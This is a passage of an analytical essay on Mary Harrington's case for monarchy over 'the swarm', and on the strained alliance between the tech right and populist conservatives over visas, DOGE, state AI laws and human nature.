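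She also asked whether a prime minister still outranks a man with more money than the GDP of Finland. That compares a fortune with one year's national income. Money also proved less decisive than she implied, since four months later Reform, still led by Farage, won more seats than any other party in England's local elections.

### From the printing press to the king

Harrington gives the history behind this in *The King and the Swarm* (First Things, August/September 2025). She says medieval Christians believed God had given everything its form and purpose, and saw a king as the head of a body made up of his people. Then printing spread reading. Following the literary historian Walter Ong, she argues that reading made people more analytic, more inward and less willing to accept authority. In England, the new readers' politics led to the execution of Charles I and then, in 1688, to constitutional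 monarchy. Modern democracy came later and relied on citizens who had learned from books to weigh arguments.

On this account, mass democracy began to fail as soon as it arrived. In the early twentieth century, governments extended the vote to nearly every adult just as radio, and later television, began to compete with print. Governments used broadcasting for propaganda and handed more decisions to officials. The internet has since eliminated what remained of the reading public. Harrington cites reports of falling scores for reasoning and concentration, a professor whose students cannot get through a serious novel, and her own count on a flight from San Francisco to Boston, where about one passenger in ten was reading a book. She concludes that people formed by screens are "the wrong kind of subject" for democracy.

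The decline in reading is worrying, but democracy depends less on reading than Harrington thinks. India held its first general election in 1951–52, when fewer than one Indian in five could read, and its voters have voted out many governments since. The Soviet Union taught nearly everyone to read without becoming a democracy. Harrington could reply that highly literate people wrote India's constitution, but that would mean a democracy can manage with a minority of serious readers, which is what she expects the West to have.

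She then in effect answers Thiel. People who scroll get worse at following a long argument, she says, but better at spotting patterns, so they may start to see form and purpose as real features of the world again. They will then notice that the swarm falsely claims to express the people's will. Even a seemingly leaderless swarm of bees is governed by the nature of bees, which exists before any particular hive. A government that claims to have no head must likewise be directed by some hidden principle, she argues, and the public senses that this principle is not their own good.

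Harrington thinks the public misses friendship with its rulers. She takes the idea from Thomas Aquinas, who thought a king's friendship with his subjects lay mostly in his attention to the common good. She thinks Trump appeals to voters because they sense that he has real affection for them, which a bureaucracy cannot have.

Her evidence that scrolling improves pattern recognition is her own observation and a teacher's report passed on by the economist Tyler Cowen. Her later writing also gives reason to doubt that people would use the skill well. In a July column for UnHerd (2026), she writes that a post-literate public is readier to believe in "curses, demons and Satanic pedophile rings", and she calls the electorate "easily-manipulated". People who look for patterns everywhere will find some that aren't there. Yet her case for a king assumes that the public can recognize false political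 friendship, since she maintains that such friendship is the hardest thing to fake for long online.

### Bukele and government by AI agents

Harrington's example of a modern king is Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador. She says he makes policy in the ordinary way but also wins loyalty online with carefully made images and attacks on his critics, much as earlier monarchs did with processions. He has called himself "Philosopher King" on X. She admires his combination of firm policing, concern for ordinary citizens and enthusiasm for technology, and doesn't seem troubled by his indifference to procedure. A ruler like this doesn't have to choose between king and swarm, because he becomes the swarm's head or, in Aristotle's terms, its formal cause.

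She says little about the drawbacks of Bukele's rule. His government has jailed more than 80,000 people, many of them without trial, under a state of emergency that began in March 2022. Murders have fallen steeply, and voters re-elected him by a landslide in 2024, although the constitution had long barred consecutive terms. In July 2025 his party's legislators abolished presidential term limits. He has shown his popularity by winning elections, which makes him an odd example of what comes after them. His friendship with Salvadorans will be easier to judge if a majority of them ever want him to leave office.

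In the last part of the First Things essay, Harrington expects AI agents to shrink the administrative class, the officials who now run the state. She says classical liberals who hope this will bring back small government may be disappointed, because the likelier result is "big government mediated by big data", with machines doing the officials' work. She says this would be the worst tyranny if nobody were in charge of it, and a king would then be "urgently necessary" because he would have a human head for judgement and a human heart for friendship.

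Her fear is reasonable, because if a machine refuses someone a pension, they may never find a person who can explain why. But a king could make matters worse. Rulers have always needed clerks and soldiers to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refuse. A king who gives his orders to machines is free of that restraint, and Harrington doesn't suggest a replacement for it.

The essay also leaves out who would own the machines. She comes closer to this question in the UnHerd column, where she writes that AI threatens to centralise power and wipe out what remains of the middle class, and that "an unimaginably wealthy aristocracy" already does most of the power-broking. If she is right, the choice she offered in 2022 between human lords and a swarm was misleading, because the lords own much of the swarm's machinery. Musk, for example, owns the website where she thought the swarm formed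 its opinions. She now expects a permanent oligarchy or even a permanent ruler, and she doesn't present this as good news. She ends by asking, half in jest, whether the Windsors are "up to the job".

### Alan Jacobs's reply

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs answered the essay in the blog post *rescue me, O Leviathan*. He calls Harrington's vision "Leviathan 2.0", after the all-powerful sovereign that Thomas Hobbes described as a mortal god, and thinks her argument amounts to the proverb that desperate times require desperate measures. He compares her with characters in W. H. Auden's poems of the 1940s who beg some master or spirit to carry them back to an innocent past or on to a perfect future. Jacobs regards both wishes as ways of evading responsibility. He recalls that when the Israelites asked for a king, God told Samuel that they were rejecting God himself.

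Jacobs is most scornful about friendship. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953), the leader of the alien Overlords first appears with a human child resting on each arm, and humanity trusts him. By the end of the book nearly everyone is dead. "The powerful love and recognize only power," Jacobs writes, and he says Harrington already loves Big Brother.

That is unfair to someone who says only that a king "may be our least bad option" and who denies that explicit monarchy is the only possible model. A novel about aliens also can't show that no ruler has ever cared for his subjects. But Aquinas, Harrington's own authority, shared some of Jacobs's distrust. He wanted limits as well as friendship, and in *De Regno*, the treatise she quotes on the friendship of good kings, he advises people to arrange the government so that the king has no opportunity to become a tyrant. Harrington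 treats checks and balances as a sign that rulers and ruled are adversaries, so she has little to offer subjects whose king stops being their friend.

Neither of the two letters about the essay in First Things' *Letters—November 2025* (2025) disputes its case for a king. Richard Stith adds that printing separated law from custom and so gave legislatures the power to change right into wrong. Thomas Pfizenmaier, who otherwise admires the essay, objects to its portrait of Isaac Newton as someone who thought the world was built up from particles. Newton believed that God made the universe and constantly upheld it. If Newton could do physics without giving up divine purposes, then modern science did not depend on abandoning them, though Harrington tends to assume it did.

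### Would a Caesar protect the human form?

It is consistent to think that magnates are wrong about human nature but less bad than a swarm. The practical problem is that having a visible ruler to blame does people little good unless they can remove him, and voters can't remove Thiel or Musk, whom they never elected.

The faceless bodies Harrington dislikes are among the few that can stop a magnate from altering human beings. When she asked Thiel which political levers he would pull to restart progress, he answered "Zoning laws and the FDA", the latter being the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. His example was a cure for dementia, which Harrington's test would allow because it would restore a normal human ability. But in 2022 the FDA also rejected the first request by Musk's company Neuralink to test its implant in people, and it agreed only the following year. The agency judges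 whether products are safe and effective rather than defending human nature, and it approved the Pill in 1960. Still, its officials were able to refuse Musk, which they could hardly have done if he had held the power of a Caesar.

Harrington's *The King and the Swarm*, due in June 2027, may complicate her preference further. According to the publisher's description, she will argue that human beings have already merged with their machines through a worldwide mesh of digital devices, including the phones in their pockets. That would presumably include a king. If the merger has reshaped "even consciousness itself", as the description puts it, she will have to explain why his judgement would be any more human than that of the officials he replaced.

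## Can the technology industry and the populist right stay allied?

Harrington thinks the alliance can last if both sides agree that human beings have a stable nature. She wants that agreement to replace dislike of "woke" politics as the main bond between traditional conservatives and the tech right. When she wrote *Imago DEI* in late 2024, she called the existing bond "thin and fragile". The two sides needn't agree on where human nature comes from, so a technologist could accept the idea as a working premise without believing in God.

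Under Harrington's terms, the technologists would have to give up projects meant to redesign people, such as breeding children for superintelligence, but they could still build rockets and reactors. She says the right must dismiss "in Schmittian terms" anyone who sets out to undermine the human form, including people who consider themselves right-wing. The phrase refers to the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who thought that politics rests on telling friends from enemies. Harrington doesn't say whom the right should dismiss, but this would seem to include Thiel, who told her that transhumanism isn't radical enough.

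Conservatives would have to give up any hope of rejecting technology wholesale, which Harrington thinks is unrealistic in America, where even conservatives tell a national story that mixes natural law and providence with "radical innovation". They would also have to work with people who disagree with them about abortion. Harrington admits that the factions lack the shared assumptions to settle the moral status of the unborn, but thinks they can agree on the human form anyway. That is harder than she suggests, because several of the disputed technologies begin with embryos in a laboratory, and whether someone regards screening them as medicine or as killing depends on what they think an embryo is. Harrington accepts screening for disease, but many of the Christians she needs in the coalition would not.

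She does not appear to have revised these terms since.

### Hierarchy, reality and the family

The essayist N. S. Lyons had described something very close to Harrington's Right-modernism early in 2024. *The Rise of the Right-Wing Progressives* argues that Andreessen is not a conservative, because someone who expects everything in the future to be better than the past has no reason to conserve anything. In Lyons's account, conservatives loathe woke politics for attacking the family and the moral order, while right-wing progressives loathe it for degrading meritocracy and slowing innovation. He thinks right-wing progressives would back free markets, an enlightened authoritarian or a monarch, whichever produced the most progress.

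Lyons and Harrington differ over what makes someone right-wing. For Lyons, it is valuing hierarchy, which means being willing to rank some things as better than others. This definition includes both conservatives and right-wing progressives. In First Things' *Reactionary Hope*, a review essay about women on the far right, Harrington defines the right as a "constantly renewed rearguard action against the solvent effects of modernity". The tech right isn't right-wing by that definition, which helps explain why she calls any attack on the human form "leftist", even when the attackers despise equality.

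Lyons's usage is closer to the ordinary one, but a shared belief in hierarchy alone is a weak basis for an alliance, because two people who believe in ranking things can rank them in opposite orders. A devout Catholic may put a faithful marriage above a brilliant career, while a founder may put the career first.

R. R. Reno tries to supply the missing agreement in *A New Fusionism*, published in First Things in early 2025. The original fusionism was the Cold War pact between free-marketeers and traditionalists, who both feared the power of the state. Reno accepts Lyons's point about hierarchy and adds that the rankings have to rest on something real. He says that conservatives and technologists both believe some differences between people are natural, whereas the left treats them as social constructions. He therefore proposes an alliance based on "the authority of reality".

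Reno's test case is Heliospect, a company that screens embryos for traits including intelligence. He considers its business immoral because, in his view, it destroys human beings and separates sex from reproduction. He contrasts his objection with that of Katie Hasson, who told the Guardian that such screening reinforces the belief that inequality "comes from biology rather than social causes". Reno thinks that he and the company disagree about reality, and that Hasson denies the biological differences at issue exist.

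Technologists could accept Reno's terms more easily than Harrington's, but Reno's would achieve less. An engineer who wants to alter the genes for intelligence must already believe that genes and intelligence are real, and he can respect those facts and still alter the genes. Harrington's condition would require him to leave them alone, so he has more reason to refuse it. Reno seems aware of this limitation. He hopes some technologists will change their minds about God, and suggests that Andreessen contact the archbishop of San Francisco.

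Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen's firm, made a more practical offer in a Washington talk in February 2025, which Tablet magazine published as "The Great Tech–Family Alliance". *The Tech–Trad Alliance* (Ehrett, 2026) reports that she wanted technology to make America "pro-family again" by making it easier to work from home and cheaper to educate children, with AI as an "infinitely patient" tutor for every child. She presented uncontrolled state power as the common threat.

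Harrington also wants husbands and wives to work from home, so the two agree on at least one policy. But Boyle's approach has the advantage that people can act on it without first agreeing on a doctrine of human nature. Parents can want remote jobs, and a founder can sell the software that makes them possible, each for their own reasons. As Reno says, "Political coalitions are not made in philosophy seminars." Harrington would probably be warier of the tutor, since her complaint about enclosure is that the market takes over what families and custom used to do.

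### Visas and government cuts

The first big quarrel broke out before Donald Trump returned to office. A few days before Christmas 2024, he named the Indian-born venture capitalist Sriram Krishnan as a White House adviser on AI. New Lines Magazine's *Musk and MAGA Fight Over Visas* recounts how this led to an online fight between Trump's supporters and advisers such as Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy. The argument soon moved to the H-1B visa, which lets American companies hire skilled workers from abroad. About 65,000 people a year receive one, according to The Free Press, and technology companies like the programme partly because they can pay these workers less than Americans. Its defenders said the talent wasn't available at home. Hetzner (2024), in *Trump’s MAGA base is turning on Elon Musk*, reports that conservative opponents called the programme predatory.

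Trump sided with Musk within days. Walsh (2024), in *The DOGE Bros Win a Battle Against the MAGA Faithful*, wondered whether that would last. It didn't, and in September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions.

The Nation (2025) described the dispute as a familiar one between employers who want cheap immigrant labour and nativists who want less immigration, which seems mostly right. Ramaswamy came nearest to Harrington's concerns when he wrote that American culture had "venerated mediocrity over excellence" and celebrated the prom queen over the maths olympiad champion. Many populists took this as an insult to their country. Both groups believed in excellence but disagreed about which kind to admire. Neither was proposing to alter the human form, so both could have accepted Harrington's terms and still disagreed about visas.

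The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body Musk led in 2025, should have been easier to agree on. Ehrett calls it brilliant in principle, because conservatives wanted a smaller administrative state and technologists wanted less red tape. Musk had talked of saving $2 trillion, but federal spending rose that year. He left at the end of May and within days was publicly fighting with Trump over a spending bill. Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* (2025) says the two have since "seemingly made amends".

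The political writer Richard Hanania had already explained the failure in UnHerd that March. Hanania favours free markets and small government, and once expected the tech right to make conservatism smarter. He now thinks the traits that make people successful in business don't transfer to government. Government has no measure of success as clear as a company's profits, so Musk counted the employees he fired and the money he saved. Hanania thinks this serves even libertarian goals poorly, since a drug regulator with fewer staff takes longer to approve drugs. The largest sums were in entitlements and defence, which Congress wouldn't let Musk touch. Hanania adds that a founder can ignore his rivals and rely on optimism, but a politician has to placate opponents who may soon be back in power.

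Hanania's explanation of DOGE is better than anything in *Imago DEI*, because a reformer with an Aristotelian view of human nature would have faced the same obstacles in Congress. But he is explaining why the tech right governed badly. That doesn't explain why its allies turned on it, since populists might have objected even more to a competent tech right.

### State AI laws and electricity bills

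The populist right got a chance to object in the summer of 2025, after Republicans in Congress attached a measure to Trump's main spending bill that would have kept states from enforcing their own AI laws, at first for ten years. On *War Room*, the populist Steve Bannon's programme, the lawyer Mike Davis called the measure an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In *Tech Progress in Weimar America*, Barthold writes that Bannon and Davis were reportedly instrumental in its removal, and sees in the episode "a clash of visions" between a tech right that champions growth and a populist right that stresses heritage.

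Such a clash did happen, but the populists' public case was largely about power. Davis complained about monopolies and legal immunity. Bannon told Blaze Media that the fundamental question was "Who controls the country?" Even *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*, a religious argument in First Things, accuses the "barons of big tech" of gathering power into "vanishingly fewer hands". American populists said much the same about railway owners in the 1890s. Every Democratic senator also voted to remove the measure, so the vote is weak evidence of what conservatives think a person is.

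The wider argument over AI is partly about human nature. Bannon's programme has a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen, who attacks brain chips and the merging of people with machines in terms that Harrington would recognise. In a smaller example, Melania Trump told technology executives that it was their duty to treat AI "as we would our own children". *The right's looming war over AI*, in the Christian magazine WORLD, welcomed her caution but replied that the interests of children must come far above those of AI. This disagreement is about the standing of human beings, so a compromise over wages would not settle it.

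The populists could win a vote in Congress, but they could not persuade the president. In December 2025 Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

By 2026 AI was raising household electricity bills, and Pearls and Irritations' *The Tech Right and MAGA are heading for a collision* argued that this made the contradictions in Trump's coalition harder to ignore. But any industry that used as much electricity would provoke the same quarrel over power bills, so it has little to do with human nature.

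### Did the alliance collapse?

Ehrett writes that the break was inevitable because the two sides' "rival visions of human personhood" could not coexist for long, which is nearly Harrington's explanation. In Ehrett's account, conservatives see a person as a finite body, born into a particular family and place, while Silicon Valley sees such limits as things to overcome. The metaverse and the blockchain raised the same conflict but, unlike AI, fizzled out before anyone had to resolve it.

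Ehrett's evidence is more mixed than his conclusion. He cites a "new eugenics" in Silicon Valley, which is what Harrington warned about. But he says the alliance broke down in practical politics over what people who lose their jobs to AI are supposed to do instead. He recalls a prominent investor who promised that AI would create many small businesses. Ehrett chased him down a hallway to ask what kind, and learned that he meant AI replacements for call centres. Ehrett writes that a single mother who loses her call-centre job needs work immediately to feed her children.

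That is a conflict over wages. Ehrett would say it goes deeper, since he believes most people crave work by nature and could not simply live on payments funded by AI. He may be right, but the deeper conflict would become visible only if people were offered the payments and were still unhappy. Nobody has made a serious offer, so lost wages are enough to explain the conflict so far.

The word "collapse" also seems inconsistent with his complaint that the technology industry is now "in the driver's seat". An unequal partnership, in which one side gets most of what it wants, can still last. After Musk and Trump fell out, The Spectator's *The tech right-MAGA alliance is far from over* argued that the alliance would survive. However, one definition it gives of the tech right is "Technology people who aren’t crazy leftists", which is the sort of bond Harrington calls thin. The Argument goes further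 than The Spectator and disputes that the tech right and Trump's populism were ever at odds.

History gives some support to the view that the alliance will survive. New Lines Magazine compares today's factions with the Republicans of the 1960s, when traditionalists committed to virtue fought libertarians committed to freedom. They never settled the argument, yet Republicans won five of the six presidential elections from 1968 to 1988. Harrington could reply, with some justification, that the free market was eroding the traditionalists' way of life all that time. But an alliance can last even if it is bad for conservatives. Fear of the Soviet Union helped hold the old coalition together, and a shared dislike of the left may do something similar for this one.

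Some on the right want their own philosophy of technology, so that they don't have to choose between the industry's and none. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Right Needs a Tech Philosophy* (2025) starts from the same war on two fronts that Harrington describes, against the left and against technology. The think tank takes seriously Paul Kingsnorth's suspicion that these are one opponent, since liberals want to break the limits on identity and accelerationists the limits on physical power. Conservatives who agreed would have to rethink their everyday use of technology as well as their politics.

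*Can There Be a Conservative Futurism?*, published in The New Atlantis, suggests a philosophy that would be "postliberal but not premodern", would value physical invention as well as software, and would not assume that progress makes people less religious. A writer in The American Conservative similarly advises the right not to turn against its builders, but argues that the habits of people who scale companies cannot answer questions about family or nation.

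Harrington contributes a rule about bodies to this debate. It could help a Republican senator judge breeding for intelligence, but it has no bearing on visas, data centres or the call-centre worker, which the coalition has mostly fought over. The rule also works only if both sides mean the same thing by human nature. Andreessen already professes the "constrained vision" that Ehrett places at the heart of conservatism. Reno takes him at his word, while Lyons thinks the rest of the manifesto contradicts it. Andreessen could just as easily profess a stable human nature and say that its most stable feature is the urge to overcome limits.
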